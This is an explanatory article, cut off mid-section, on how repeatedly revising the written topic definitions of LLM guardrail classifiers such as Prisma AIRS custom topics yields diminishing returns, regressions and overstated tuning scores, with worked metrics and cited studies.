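# Diminishing returns and overfitting when classifier definitions are revised repeatedly

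## Classifier definitions and the loop that revises them

A guardrail is a filter between a large language model and its users. It checks inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks or flags text that breaks a policy. In *A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of LLM Content Filtering*, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes guardrails from alignment, in which developers train the model itself to behave safely. A guardrail produces a false positive when it blocks harmless text and a false negative when it lets harmful text through.

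Many guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Many of these work from a written definition that describes the category, sometimes with rules and examples. Organisations write their own definitions because the same category of risk can mean different things in finance, law and programming. This problem motivated *PolyGuard*, a dataset of safety policies and test cases from eight such domains.

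A first definition usually misses some cases and wrongly catches others. People, and now AI agents, test the definition, read its mistakes, rewrite it and test again. The first revisions tend to help most. Later ones may add nothing, break cases that were right before, or raise the score on the test file without improving the classifier's results on new texts. Product documentation and engineering articles describe this loop in detail but report few results from it.

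### How a classifier follows a written definition

An ordinary classifier learns its category from labelled examples, often thousands of them, so changing the category requires new labels and retraining. A zero-shot classifier receives the category as part of its input. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* documents a guardrail of this type. The operator writes short topic descriptions, and the model compares the meaning of each incoming prompt with every description and returns a relevance score for each. A rule set by the operator then blocks, challenges or logs the request based on those scores. The operator can revise a description without changing the model's parameters.

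Small changes to a definition's wording can change which inputs match it. In Cloudflare's example, the description "financial advice" matches a question about putting savings into index funds, but it also matches a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report. Of the two, "seeking financial advice" matches only the question.

Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' security product for AI applications, has a similar feature. *New Features* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) introduced it as "custom topic guardrails", which let a customer choose topics to allow or block in prompts and responses. Each definition consists of a name, a description and a few example prompts. The classifier works on meaning, not keywords. According to *prisma-airs-custom-topics* (scthornton, 2026), a library of ready-made definitions, a blunt request for bomb-making instructions and a technical question about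 synthesising explosive compounds match the same topic without sharing a keyword.

### Measuring a definition

To score a definition, someone has to collect prompts and label each one as a text that the guardrail should catch or a text that it should pass. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the first group that the guardrail catches. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the second group that it passes. With TP and FN for the numbers of violations caught and missed, and TN and FP for the numbers of harmless prompts passed and blocked:

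TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

TNR = TN / (TN + FP)

Coverage = the smaller of TPR and TNR

Prisma AIRS CLI's *Metrics & Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a command-line tool that manages AIRS, defines coverage as the smaller of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). It uses the smaller rate because either one alone is easy to push to 100%. A guardrail that blocks everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so its coverage is 0%. On a file with equal numbers of prompts that should be blocked and prompts that should be allowed, it would still have an accuracy of 50% and a score of 0.67 on F1, a common measure that combines precision with TPR.

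In AIRS, custom "block" topics on explosives and some other sensitive subjects trigger the product's built-in safety layers, according to Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Optimization*. AIRS then blocks even completely unrelated prompts, which produces a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. Changing the topic's description has no visible effect.

A tutorial from the same documentation, Prisma AIRS CLI's *Generate & Evaluate Custom Topic Guardrails*, works through a topic for financial fraud. Its description reads "Techniques and instructions for committing financial fraud", and its two examples concern forging a check and skimming credit cards. The test file mixes requests for help with fraud and legitimate questions about finance. Some of the legitimate questions are deliberately close to the line, such as how anti-money-laundering rules work. The tutorial shows this result:

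| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with fraud (40) | 38 | 2 |
| Legitimate questions (40) | 1 | 39 |

TPR is 38/40 (0.95) and TNR is 39/40 (0.975), so coverage is 0.95. One of the two misses is a question about filing fraudulent warranty claims. The one wrongly blocked prompt comes from a victim of identity theft asking what to do.

A coverage of 0.95 is imprecise when it is measured on only 40 prompts. For 38 out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. The score could plausibly come from a definition that misses one fraud request in seven or from one that misses one in fifty. With 380 out of 400, the interval would narrow to between 92.4% and 96.7%. Even these ranges are optimistic, because they are valid only if the prompts are a random sample of what users will send, and somebody wrote the prompts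 in this file by hand.

Comparing two versions on the same file is no easier. Suppose an earlier version of the fraud definition caught 36 of the 40 requests, and the new one catches the same 36 and two more. The comparison then depends on only two prompts. If the versions were equally good and each changed verdict were a coin toss, both changes would favour the new version one time in four. The tutorial recommends files of 50 to 100 prompts, as a compromise between signal and the number of calls to the service. Files of that size can expose a badly wrong definition but cannot rank two good ones, which is mostly what the loop has to do after the first few revisions.

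### The loop, step by step

The AIRS tool contains no language model for this work. It supplies separate commands, and a person or a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI runs them by following a file of instructions. Before the first definition the agent measures a baseline on the unmodified security profile (the set of checks that AIRS applies to an application), a step in the architecture page that is also titled Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Optimization*. Then the cycle begins:

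1. The agent writes a definition with a name, a description and examples. The name stays fixed from then on.
2. It applies the topic to the security profile and marks it as "block" or "allow".
3. It scores the definition on a fixed file of labelled prompts.
4. It reads the errors. The output lists every prompt that the guardrail misclassified.
5. It looks for a pattern in the errors and edits the description or the examples, one thing at a time, then applies and scores the new version.
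6. If coverage on the file has risen, it keeps the new version as the one to beat. Otherwise it restores the old description and the old examples together.

The agent logs each round and returns to the errors. In the tutorial, it stops after five rejected edits in a row, but as described on the architecture page, it continues until someone interrupts it.

An earlier version of the tool had a language model write new test prompts as it went along. Prisma AIRS CLI's *Design Decisions* explains that the prompt file is now fixed to make the scores reproducible and take the language model out of the measurement. According to the same page, the worse error for a "block" topic is letting a dangerous prompt through, so the agent should widen the definition. If the guardrail is for an "allow" topic, blocking a legitimate conversation is worse, and the agent should sharpen the description. A model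 that isn't told which kind of topic it is editing tends to make the guardrail catch more, which harms "allow" topics.

The Spanish bank Santander has published a comparable tool, autoguardrails. Its engineers took the idea from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent searches for improvements to training code. Santander's tool searches for improvements to a single text file, the guardrail policy. It keeps the test cases fixed, along with the instructions for the judge, the model that decides whether a response passes. The bank works on the text because many organisations cannot retrain the model they use, either because another company hosts it or because retraining costs too much.

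Autoguardrails measures the share of adversarial prompts that get through (the attack success rate, or 1 minus the TPR on attacks) and the share of benign prompts that pass (the benign pass rate, which corresponds to TNR). It keeps an edit only if the attack success rate falls and the benign pass rate drops by no more than 2 percentage points.

This rule and the AIRS rule can give different results. For example, an edit might lower a guardrail's TPR from 0.99 to 0.86 and raise its TNR from 0.80 to 0.85. The AIRS loop would keep this edit because coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.85, although the guardrail now misses 14% of violations instead of 1%. Santander's rule would reject it. Santander's rule also rejects an edit that unblocks many wrongly blocked prompts but leaves attack success unchanged, while the AIRS loop would keep that edit whenever TNR was the lower rate.

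The effect of Santander's 2-point limit also depends on the size of the file. With 40 benign prompts, a single new false positive is a 2.5-point loss, so the limit allows none. With a large file, it allows a small loss at each edit. If each edit is always compared with the last policy kept, ten accepted edits could together block up to 20 percentage points of legitimate traffic, unless the operator also enforces a fixed floor.

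### A warning about extended refinement

According to the Prisma AIRS CLI documentation, the best results usually come from the first few iterations of the loop, and extended refinement "often degrades coverage". Few published statements about guardrail definitions address the effect of repeated revision this directly.

It concerns only "allow" topics, which define what a chatbot may discuss; the guardrail flags everything else. In the tutorial's second example, the topic is the Houston Astros baseball team, so the guardrail should pass a question about the team's manager and flag one about the weather in Houston. According to the documentation, such topics can typically reach 40% to 70% coverage. AIRS matches them by broad similarity of meaning, so adding words to a definition, even to exclude something, can make it match related subjects. A classifier that reads a long policy and reasons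 about it might respond quite differently to the same edits. Advice on the length of a topic description also varies between products. Cloudflare recommends three to six words, and Netskope, another security company, recommends more than five.

The documentation also gives no data to support the claim, such as the number of runs, the scores by iteration or the size of the decline. From the published record, the claim doesn't appear to be an official statement by the vendor. The account cdot65 distributes *Prisma AIRS CLI* as an open-source package under its own name and hosts the documentation on its web pages. The author line of another cdot65 project, *Strata Cloud Manager Ansible Collection*, names Calvin Remsburg as the person behind the account. The warning is best read as a practitioner's observation from working with the product.

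If a loop reverts every edit that doesn't raise coverage, its final score on its own file can't be lower than its starting score, except through random variation in the classifier's answers. The decline must therefore have appeared in the rejected edits, on other prompts, or in a different loop.

The tool's history makes the last possibility plausible. The same sentence already appears in Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Generation*, which describes the earlier loop with a built-in language model. From the second iteration onward, that loop carried forward the tests the definition had failed and added new model-written prompts and checks for regressions (cases the previous definition got right and the new one got wrong). Version 2.0.0 removed the built-in loop, according to Prisma AIRS CLI's *Release Notes*, but the sentence remained.

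Carrying failures forward makes the test harder. Suppose a definition handles 80% of new prompts correctly, so it fails on 10 of the 50 prompts in the first round. If the next round consists of those 10 and 40 new ones, the unchanged definition gets 32 of 50 right, or 64%. The regression checks would offset part of this drop, since they consist of cases the definition had already got right. Some of the decline the maintainer saw may therefore have come from the tests rather than the definitions, but nobody can tell how much without the scores.

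Santander's engineers offer some independent support. Across the bank's projects, they repeatedly saw a small change fix one case and break behaviour that already worked. But they give no counts, and they do not say that late edits cause more damage than early ones.

### Tuning sets, held-out sets and sealed test sets

In the AIRS tutorial, the same file supplies the errors that guide each edit and the coverage figure that the agent reports at the end. Standard practice in machine learning is to use one dataset to guide revisions and another to measure the final result.

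A tuning set is the fixed evaluation set whose scores or errors guide the revisions. Whoever edits the definition should read this set closely to see what is going wrong. A held-out set consists of labelled inputs that play no part in writing or choosing revisions. It gives an estimate, during revision, of how the definition performs on inputs it wasn't tailored to. A sealed test set is a held-out set that the team uses once, after freezing the definition, to get the figure it will report.

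The sealed set exists because a team that checks its held-out score after every revision will eventually prefer the version that scored better there, even if nobody has read any of the errors. The held-out set then starts to work as a second tuning set.

The AIRS tool and autoguardrails both keep their test cases fixed, so nobody can improve a score by dropping the difficult prompts, and versions of a definition can be compared fairly. But a fixed test set is not a held-out set if the agent revising the definition has read the errors in it, because the agent can then write a definition to fit those particular cases.

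For example, an agent could add "filing false warranty claims" to the definition's examples to fix the missed prompt about warranty claims. The guardrail would then probably catch that prompt, raising TPR from 38/40 to 39/40. The classifier might now also catch requests for help with other false claims, such as insurance or expense claims, or the edit might only cover warranties. TPR on the tuning set would be 39/40 in either case. Testing ten new prompts about other kinds of false claims would help show whether the edit generalized.

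### Shrinking gains, deterioration and overstated scores

Three things can happen as revisions accumulate, and they look different once there are scores on new inputs to set beside the tuning score.

| | Coverage on the tuning set | Coverage on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking gains | Rises by less and less | Rises by less and less |
| Real deterioration | Falls, or stays level if the loop reverts bad edits | Falls |
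| Overstated score | Rises | Rises by less, stalls or falls |

Diminishing returns, or shrinking gains, can occur without any error. A definition whose coverage rises from 60% to 80%, then to 84% and 85%, is still improving, and the only loss is the effort spent on the last few edits.

Real deterioration means that the classifier has become worse at its task. An edit may have widened the definition until it covers legitimate questions, or narrowed it until it misses violations. The tuning set will show this if it happens to contain prompts of the affected kind.

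A definition is overfitted when it has come to fit peculiarities of the tuning set, so that part of its gain on that set does not carry over to new inputs. The tuning score then overstates the classifier's performance on new inputs, but the classifier may still be better than it was at the start. If tuning coverage rises from 80% to 95% while coverage on new prompts rises from 80% to 85%, the revisions have helped, but by a third as much as the tuning score indicates. If coverage on new prompts falls to 75%, the revisions have made the definition worse. A team that looks only at the tuning set will see 95% in both cases.

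## Why the first revisions gain the most

A classifier's mistakes tend to fall into types. A fraud definition might wrongly block many questions from victims of fraud, miss several requests about false insurance claims, and make a few unrelated errors. Whoever revises the definition will usually notice and fix the largest group first. The next revision addresses a smaller group, so it removes fewer errors.

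### An example with ten types of error

Suppose a definition produces ten types of error. The second type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on down to the tenth. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law, because word frequencies roughly follow it. The relative frequencies add up to:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 ≈ 2.93

The first type therefore accounts for 1/2.93 of all errors, or 34%. The first three account for 1.83/2.93, or 63%.

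The table starts from an error rate of 20% and assumes that each revision completely fixes the most common remaining type of error. The last column gives the expected number of errors of that type in a set of 80 prompts.

| Revision | Error rate before | Error rate after | Gain (percentage points) | Errors in 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 2nd | 13.2% | 9.8% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
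| 3rd | 9.8% | 7.5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5th | 5.8% | 4.4% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10th | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The tenth revision gains 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to measure on a set of 80 prompts, where each prompt counts for 1.25 points. Rare types are also hard to find. If the 80 prompts are a random sample, there is a 58% chance that the tenth type doesn't appear among them. The chance that it appears at least twice, the minimum needed to recognise a pattern, is about 10%.

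The gains shrink only because some types of error are more common than others and the editor fixes the common ones first. If the editor fixed the ten types in random order, every revision would gain 2 points on average.

A real revision may fix only some of the errors of one type, fix some errors of another type as well, or introduce errors in cases that were classified correctly before.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) explicitly followed this biggest-first procedure to revise annotation guidelines, the instructions that tell people or models how to label text. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, they had language models mark terms such as disease names in biomedical abstracts. A program compared the results with expert labels and grouped the mistakes, and the model then rewrote the guideline to address the largest group. In one run on ten abstracts, the largest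 group was seven missed mentions of one category of disease term. The first revision reduced the missed mentions to one, and five errors of a different type also disappeared.

On a separate set of 100 abstracts, the whole revision process raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the disease dataset, giving the models the original human-written guideline instead of a minimal prompt had already raised F1 by 0.23 to 0.27. Most of the benefit came from having a detailed guideline, before the first revision.

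### How uneven errors are in practice

In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, the practitioner Husain (2025) reports a count close to the example, from work with Nurture Boss, a company that makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team wrote notes on the assistant's conversations with users, sorted the problems into types and counted them. Three types made up over 60% of all problems.

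Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed picture in a much larger count. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, they used a language model to classify about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The three most common types made up 36% of the errors overall, and the top three made up 68% on three benchmarks that mostly test reasoning. Errors seem to be more concentrated when the tasks are alike, which would make the steeper figure a better guide for a guardrail with a single definition. But neither count includes guardrail definitions, and the shares depend on how finely the errors are divided. Splitting the largest type into five, for example, would make the same errors look more evenly spread.

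*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of distribution to give a formal account of how much a limited set of fixes can achieve. For 17 error types, the top five would account for 57% of errors under the paper's planning formula and 66% under Zipf's law. In the actual count by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, they account for 54%, so the errors are concentrated, but less than in the ten-type example.

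Arbuzov and colleagues also estimated how the cost of finding new types rises. They assume that, within one application, the number of types discovered grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. Finding *q* types then requires at least *T* failures, where:

T = exp((q − A) / σ)

*A* and σ are constants that depend on the application. With σ at 1.85, the value Arbuzov and colleagues use for planning, finding five more error types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. These multiples hold only if discovery runs close to the assumed limit. σ is also only roughly calibrated from published lists of error types, because nobody had measured how such a list grows as more failures are examined.

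Heaps' law, another common assumption, gives a gentler increase. If the number of known failure types grows with the square root of the number of failures, doubling the known types takes four times as many failures. Under either assumption, an editor soon finds no new types in a small fixed file. A definition with a 20% error rate makes about 16 mistakes on 80 prompts. Once an editor has dealt with those, the file has no more errors to study, even though rarer ones still occur in real traffic.

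### Eight cycles of revision in a simulation

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) measured a curve on a task much closer to guardrails, writing prompts that tell a language model which user comments to allow on a website. One practitioner interviewed for the paper had spent two months adjusting prompts and said that accuracy rose, "but at some point we just had to settle".

Their system generates comments that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. The user marks a wrong verdict and explains why. The system then writes three similar comments for the user to label, proposes a change to the prompt, and tests the new version on all the cases collected so far.

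For the simulation, Lee and Kahng replaced the user with four personas that followed fixed if-then rules. One rejected any profanity or insult, for example, while another tolerated harsh language and slang but rejected threats and extreme hate speech. The simulation covered two domains, a student forum and restaurant reviews. Each of the eight combinations of persona and domain went through eight cycles, and the researchers repeated each combination ten times. The average accuracy was:

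| Cycle | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.408 | |
| 1 | 0.517 | +0.109 |
| 2 | 0.528 | +0.011 |
| 3 | 0.554 | +0.026 |
| 4 | 0.570 | +0.016 |
| 5 | 0.576 | +0.006 |
| 6 | 0.583 | +0.007 |
| 7 | 0.591 | +0.008 |
| 8 | 0.588 | −0.003 |

The first cycle produced about 60% of the total gain to the peak. The last four together added 0.018.

The gains diminished as expected, but most of the errors remained. Seven cycles removed only 31% of them, compared with 89% after seven revisions in the ten-type example, and the prompts still misjudged about four comments in ten. Lee and Kahng suggest that the early cycles fixed the straightforward problems and that the remaining errors lay near subtle policy boundaries. This is plausible, but they don't report which comments the prompts still got wrong.

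The low starting accuracy may have made the gain from the first revision unusually large. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of about 0.5 on a yes-or-no decision, so the initial prompts, at 0.408, probably produced decisions that differed from the personas' in some systematic way. One edit could correct much of that. A definition that already works fairly well may have no such easy gain left.

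Lee and Kahng do not say which comments produced these scores. In a shorter experiment in the same study, they used a held-out set of 20 real comments. Accuracy on that set rose from 0.403 to 0.502 after the first revision, close to the rise from 0.408 to 0.517 in the eight-cycle experiment. The eight-cycle scores therefore probably come from held-out comments too. If so, they measure performance on new inputs, and overfitting to the collected test cases did not inflate them. If they come from the growing test set instead, the cycles aren't strictly comparable, because each one added new cases.

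The drop of 0.003 in the last cycle is too small to count as evidence of deterioration. With 80 runs and 20 comments per run, each average would cover 1,600 verdicts, and the drop would amount to about five of them. The verdicts are not independent, because the runs reuse the same comments, but even if they were, each average would have a standard error of about 0.012, four times the size of the drop. The small drop also does not prove that the eighth revision was harmless, since some prompts may have become worse while others improved.

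### Fixing a type of error instead of a single case

In the shorter experiment, Lee and Kahng tested whether the stated reasons and the similar cases helped by comparing their full procedure with a version that revised the prompt from the failed case alone. After one iteration, accuracy on the held-out comments rose from 0.403 to 0.428 with the reduced version and to 0.502 with the full procedure, about four times the gain.

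Their example of a banking chatbot illustrates the likely cause. The chatbot refuses to advise someone on managing their credit score while applying for jobs, because it treats the question as one about employment. An editor who sees only this failure might add an exception for credit scores and job applications. The stated reason supports a broader rule, that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with work or other life events. The editor can then test the rule on similar questions, such as ones about renting a flat, to check that it is neither too narrow nor too broad. In the ten-type example, adding this rule corresponds to removing a whole type of error rather than a single error.

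The experiment removed the reasons and the similar cases together, so it can't separate their effects. The simulated reasons were also better than most real ones, because each persona stated the exact rule it had applied. Human editors often have to work out their rule as they go.

A study with 16 human participants nevertheless had a similar result. Prompts written with the full system matched the participants' own labels better than prompts written in a plain editor, with an average F1 of 0.69 against 0.56. But the full system also generated test cases and suggested wording, which may account for some of the difference.

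### Similar curves in related tasks

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) revised rubrics that each contained ten yes-or-no descriptions of a text, such as "Presence of concrete threat or aggressive action framing". A language model checked each text against the rubric, and a simple statistical classifier used the answers to choose a category. Over 15 rounds, the language model received the resulting errors and replaced the descriptions that had contributed little. The procedure kept a new rubric only if it scored better.

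In a task that sorted online comments by emotion, the first accepted revision raised cross-validation accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and accuracy then levelled off. Cross-validation trains the classifier on part of the data and scores it on the rest. On test data, the final rubric scored 6.3 points higher than the first. On a credit-risk task, most of the improvement came from the first few accepted revisions, although one run produced a better rubric as late as the ninth round.

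Revision gave no benefit on news topics such as sport and business, where test accuracy went from 82.7% to 81.3%, a change well within the variation between test splits. Butler and colleagues attribute this to the categories being so clear that the first rubric already captured them. In such cases, even the first revision has little to improve.

*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) gives a second curve, for revisions of answers rather than definitions. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answer using fixed descriptions of possible flaws, such as leaving out relevant evidence. The model has no labelled errors to learn from, so the curve is only an analogy for revising definitions.

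In one task, GPT-4.1 had to find all the evidence in a scientific abstract for or against a claim. It fully recovered 74% of the evidence sets in its first answer, then 80%, 84%, 86%, 86% and 85% over five iterations, with no improvement after the third. Adding the descriptions of flaws to the initial prompt had already raised the share from 63% to 74%, a larger gain than from any later iteration.

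In another task, the model had to select the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a question. Recall, the share of relevant sentences that it selected, rose with every iteration, from 0.45 to 0.66. Precision, the share of selected sentences that were relevant, fell from 0.68 to 0.53. The smaller of the two was 0.45, 0.52, 0.57, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.53, so the best result by this measure came after two iterations. This measure is similar to coverage, which takes the smaller of TPR and TNR. Anyone tracking only recall would have seen shrinking gains and missed the loss of precision. Dewri points out that many of the wrongly selected sentences were still on themes close to the question, so the loss was milder than it appears.

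### What sets the ceiling

Some errors will remain however well the definition is written. If these made up 8 of the 20 percentage points of error in the ten-type example, perfect revisions would raise accuracy from 80% to 92%.

Ambiguous cases are one reason later revisions gain less. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), on labelling educational dialogue with language models, treats agreement between human labellers as a natural ceiling on a prompt's performance. Suppose that competent labellers split evenly on 10% of cases because those cases are unclear. A definition can then match any one labeller on only about half of them, which limits its expected accuracy to 95%. In Lee and Kahng's held-out sets, 8 of the 20 comments were deliberately borderline. Some borderline cases become clear once the organisation decides its policy and a revision records the decision, but rewording cannot settle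 cases on which the organisation has no view.

Wrong labels also lower the highest score a definition can reach, because they cause correct verdicts to be counted as errors. If 40 prompts in a file are labelled for blocking and one of those labels is wrong, a perfect definition has a TPR of 97.5%. The personas in the moderation simulation relied on a language model to identify features such as profanity or the target of a criticism, and this model was right 89% of the time. Some of the errors that remained after eight cycles may therefore have been errors in the labels.

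The underlying model also limits how much revision can help. Dewri notes that repeated self-revision adds no outside information, so it cannot make up for knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. A better definition adds information, but the model still has to apply it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.73 and DeepSeek's reasoning model reached 0.55 with the same human-written guideline for disease names. Revising the guideline raised either model's F1 by at most 0.03.

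Moderation policies show a similar gap. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches a topic on the web and drafts a detailed policy. These policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B. The gains were largest in more subjective categories, such as harassment and self-harm. For sexual content, a well-specified category, the difference was within 0.01.

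Guardrails that match text by similarity of meaning are also limited because, according to Prisma AIRS CLI, a single topic can match only content semantically close to its definition. A topic about the Houston Astros won't match questions about the Chicago Cubs, so an operator who wants to allow both needs a companion topic. Unwanted content can also be too close to the content an operator wants to match. A question about the Astros' manager may be more similar to one about the Yankees' manager than to one about the history of the Astros' uniforms. If so, a description broad enough to match both Astros questions is likely to match the Yankees question too, and narrowing it to exclude the Yankees question may also exclude the one about uniforms. Rewording the description can raise either TPR or TNR while lowering the other, but it may not be able to raise both.

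## How later edits break cases that were already right

A revised definition applies to every prompt, including the ones that the classifier was already judging correctly. An edit that fixes some errors can therefore create others:

net change in correct verdicts = cases fixed − cases broken

In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) weigh fixes against breaks to decide whether to accept a revised prompt for a model that writes database queries and Python functions. They run the old and new prompts on the same tasks. Each task scores +1 if the new prompt fixes it, −1 if the new prompt breaks it, and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is the net number of fixes per task.

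Coverage should be counted separately for violations and harmless prompts. Suppose a classifier with a fraud definition catches 36 of 40 violations and passes 37 of 40 harmless prompts. Three of the four missed violations are requests for help stealing someone's identity, so an editor adds "identity theft" to the definition. The classifier now catches all three, but it also blocks five questions it used to pass, all from victims of identity theft.

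| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 40) | 36 | 39 |
| Harmless prompts passed (of 40) | 37 | 32 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| TNR | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The edit breaks two more cases than it fixes, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Coverage falls by 10 points because all five broken cases are harmless prompts and TNR is now lower than TPR. If the edit had blocked only three harmless prompts, accuracy would have stayed the same, but coverage would still have fallen, to 0.85.

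This is real deterioration, not overfitting, and it shows up in the tuning set because the set includes questions from victims. Without those questions, the same edit could have left TNR at 0.925 and raised coverage from 0.90 to 0.925.

### Few errors left to fix, many correct cases to disturb

As a definition improves, an edit has fewer errors to fix and more correct verdicts to break. The table is calculated for a set of 80 prompts, on the assumption that each edit fixes half of the remaining errors. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that the edit can break before it does more harm than good.

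| Accuracy before the edit | Errors | Correct verdicts | Errors fixed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 8 | 72 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 4 | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |

If a classifier has accuracy *a* and an edit fixes a share *f* of its errors, the edit lowers accuracy when it breaks more than *f*(1 − *a*)/*a* of the correct verdicts. Suppose an edit to a classifier tested on 80 cases fixes half the errors and breaks 5% of the correct verdicts. At 60% accuracy, it fixes 16 cases and breaks two or three, which is a clear success. At 95%, it fixes two and breaks about four, so accuracy falls.

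Late edits could avoid this problem if they were much narrower than early ones and affected fewer cases. Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked language models as they repaired infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. It counted a regression when a security check passed before a repair and failed after it. The regression rate was 22.8% for the first repair, peaked at 29.5% for the third, and was 20.8% for the fifth. These rates describe different groups of files, because later rounds included only those that still needed repair. They don't suggest that late repairs break more than early ones, but the fifth repair was hardly safer than the first. About 37% of the regressions disappeared in a later round.

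Lu and colleagues tracked the running ratio of fixes to breaks across all accepted revisions. On a benchmark of database questions, their own method reached about 3.0. The ratio for ACE, a method that keeps adding short pieces of advice to a prompt, drifted down to about 1.2, so its later revisions, taken together, had a ratio below that.

A method with a low ratio of fixes to breaks can still produce a good result if it fixes many cases. On a benchmark of Python tasks, ACE had a ratio of 1.2 against 2.2 for the method of Lu and colleagues, but their final scores on test data were close, at 52.0% and 52.6%. The net change can also be much smaller than the number of verdicts that changed. In one experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an average of 5.2 verdicts changed per round of prompt revision, for a net gain of 0.2.

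### Exclusions that widen a definition

An editor who sees false positives will often add an exception, such as "not other baseball teams". This can have the opposite effect in a classifier that works by similarity of meaning. Prisma AIRS CLI warns that exclusion clauses do not work in "allow" topics and often increase false positives, because they add overlap with the subject the editor wants to exclude.

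Many similarity classifiers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Let the first number stand for the Houston Astros and the second for other teams. The description "Houston Astros" is then (1, 0). A question about the Yankees might be (0.6, 0.8), because the two subjects have a lot in common. To get the similarity, multiply the matching numbers and add the products:

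1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60

Now the editor adds "not other baseball teams". If the model largely ignores the word "not", the mention of other teams might move the description to (0.96, 0.28):

0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80

With a cut-off of 0.7, the guardrail now classifies the Yankees question as part of the Astros topic and lets it through. If the model had accounted for the negation and moved the description to (0.96, −0.28), the similarity would have fallen to 0.35.

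Tests of embedding models have found this weakness repeatedly. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose text embeddings fail a simple test of telling a sentence from its negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured the effect in a model that matches written descriptions to audio recordings. Changing "with" to "with no" before the name of a sound moved the description's embedding only 30% as far as changing the content did. Searches for recordings without a particular sound often returned ones that contained it.

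The problem depends on the model, however. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) compared 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentence patterns. The two groups overlapped in CLIP, a model that matches text to images, but a Sentence Transformer, which handles only text, separated them clearly. AIRS's documentation does not specify which kind of model the product uses, so the embedding explanation fits the warning but is unconfirmed.

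AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives similar advice for Bedrock Guardrails. It tells customers not to define negative topics or exceptions, such as "All contents except medical information". It offers no reason or test results, but unlike the AIRS warning, it comes from the product's vendor.

### Examples that shift the whole topic

Adding an example can also change how the classifier handles other cases. Prisma AIRS CLI's *Generate & Evaluate Custom Topic Guardrails* tells the agent that examples significantly change a topic's "semantic profile", so it should change one thing at a time.

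The fraud topic in that tutorial has only two examples, so if an editor added "filing false warranty claims" to catch the missed warranty prompt, the new example would make up a third of the list. Customers also ask about warranties for ordinary reasons, so a shop's chatbot could start blocking questions about how to claim on a broken kettle. If the editor changed the description in the same round, they could not tell from the new score which change had caused the false positives.

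### Text that gets diluted or cut off

Each correction tends to add text. In a similarity classifier, the score usually reflects the description as a whole, so every added phrase reduces the weight of the original words. A fraud description that gains clauses on warranties, insurance and expense claims may match plain requests about forged checks less strongly than before. A model that reads instructions one by one can also miss an important rule among repetitions and special cases.

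Length limits can do more sudden damage. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Applications, API Keys, Security Profiles, and Custom Topics* limits an AIRS topic description to 250 characters. According to Prisma AIRS CLI, its tool silently shortens anything longer, which can remove the positive definition and leave only the exclusions. This could happen if an editor put 250 characters of exclusions before "techniques and instructions for committing financial fraud". If the definition came first, the tool would cut exclusions instead.

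Prisma AIRS CLI's *Topic Constraints* notes that language models often write descriptions that exceed the 250-character limit. Daystrom's *AIRS Constraints*, which documents a related tool, says the software shortens such text because rejecting it would force the model to try again, at extra cost.

AIRS also limits the description and examples together to 1,000 characters. When the text exceeds the limit, both tools first drop examples from the end of the list. With a description of 250 characters, five examples fit only if they average 150 characters or less. An editor who adds a long fifth example may see no effect because the classifier never received it, and conclude that the idea was wrong.

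If a topic description is a list separated by commas, Cloudflare's classifier evaluates only the first item, so "Toyota, Ford, Audi, BMW" matches only prompts about Toyota. Adding a fifth make at the front would stop the topic from matching Toyota, while adding it at the end would change nothing.

### Why the best length depends on the classifier

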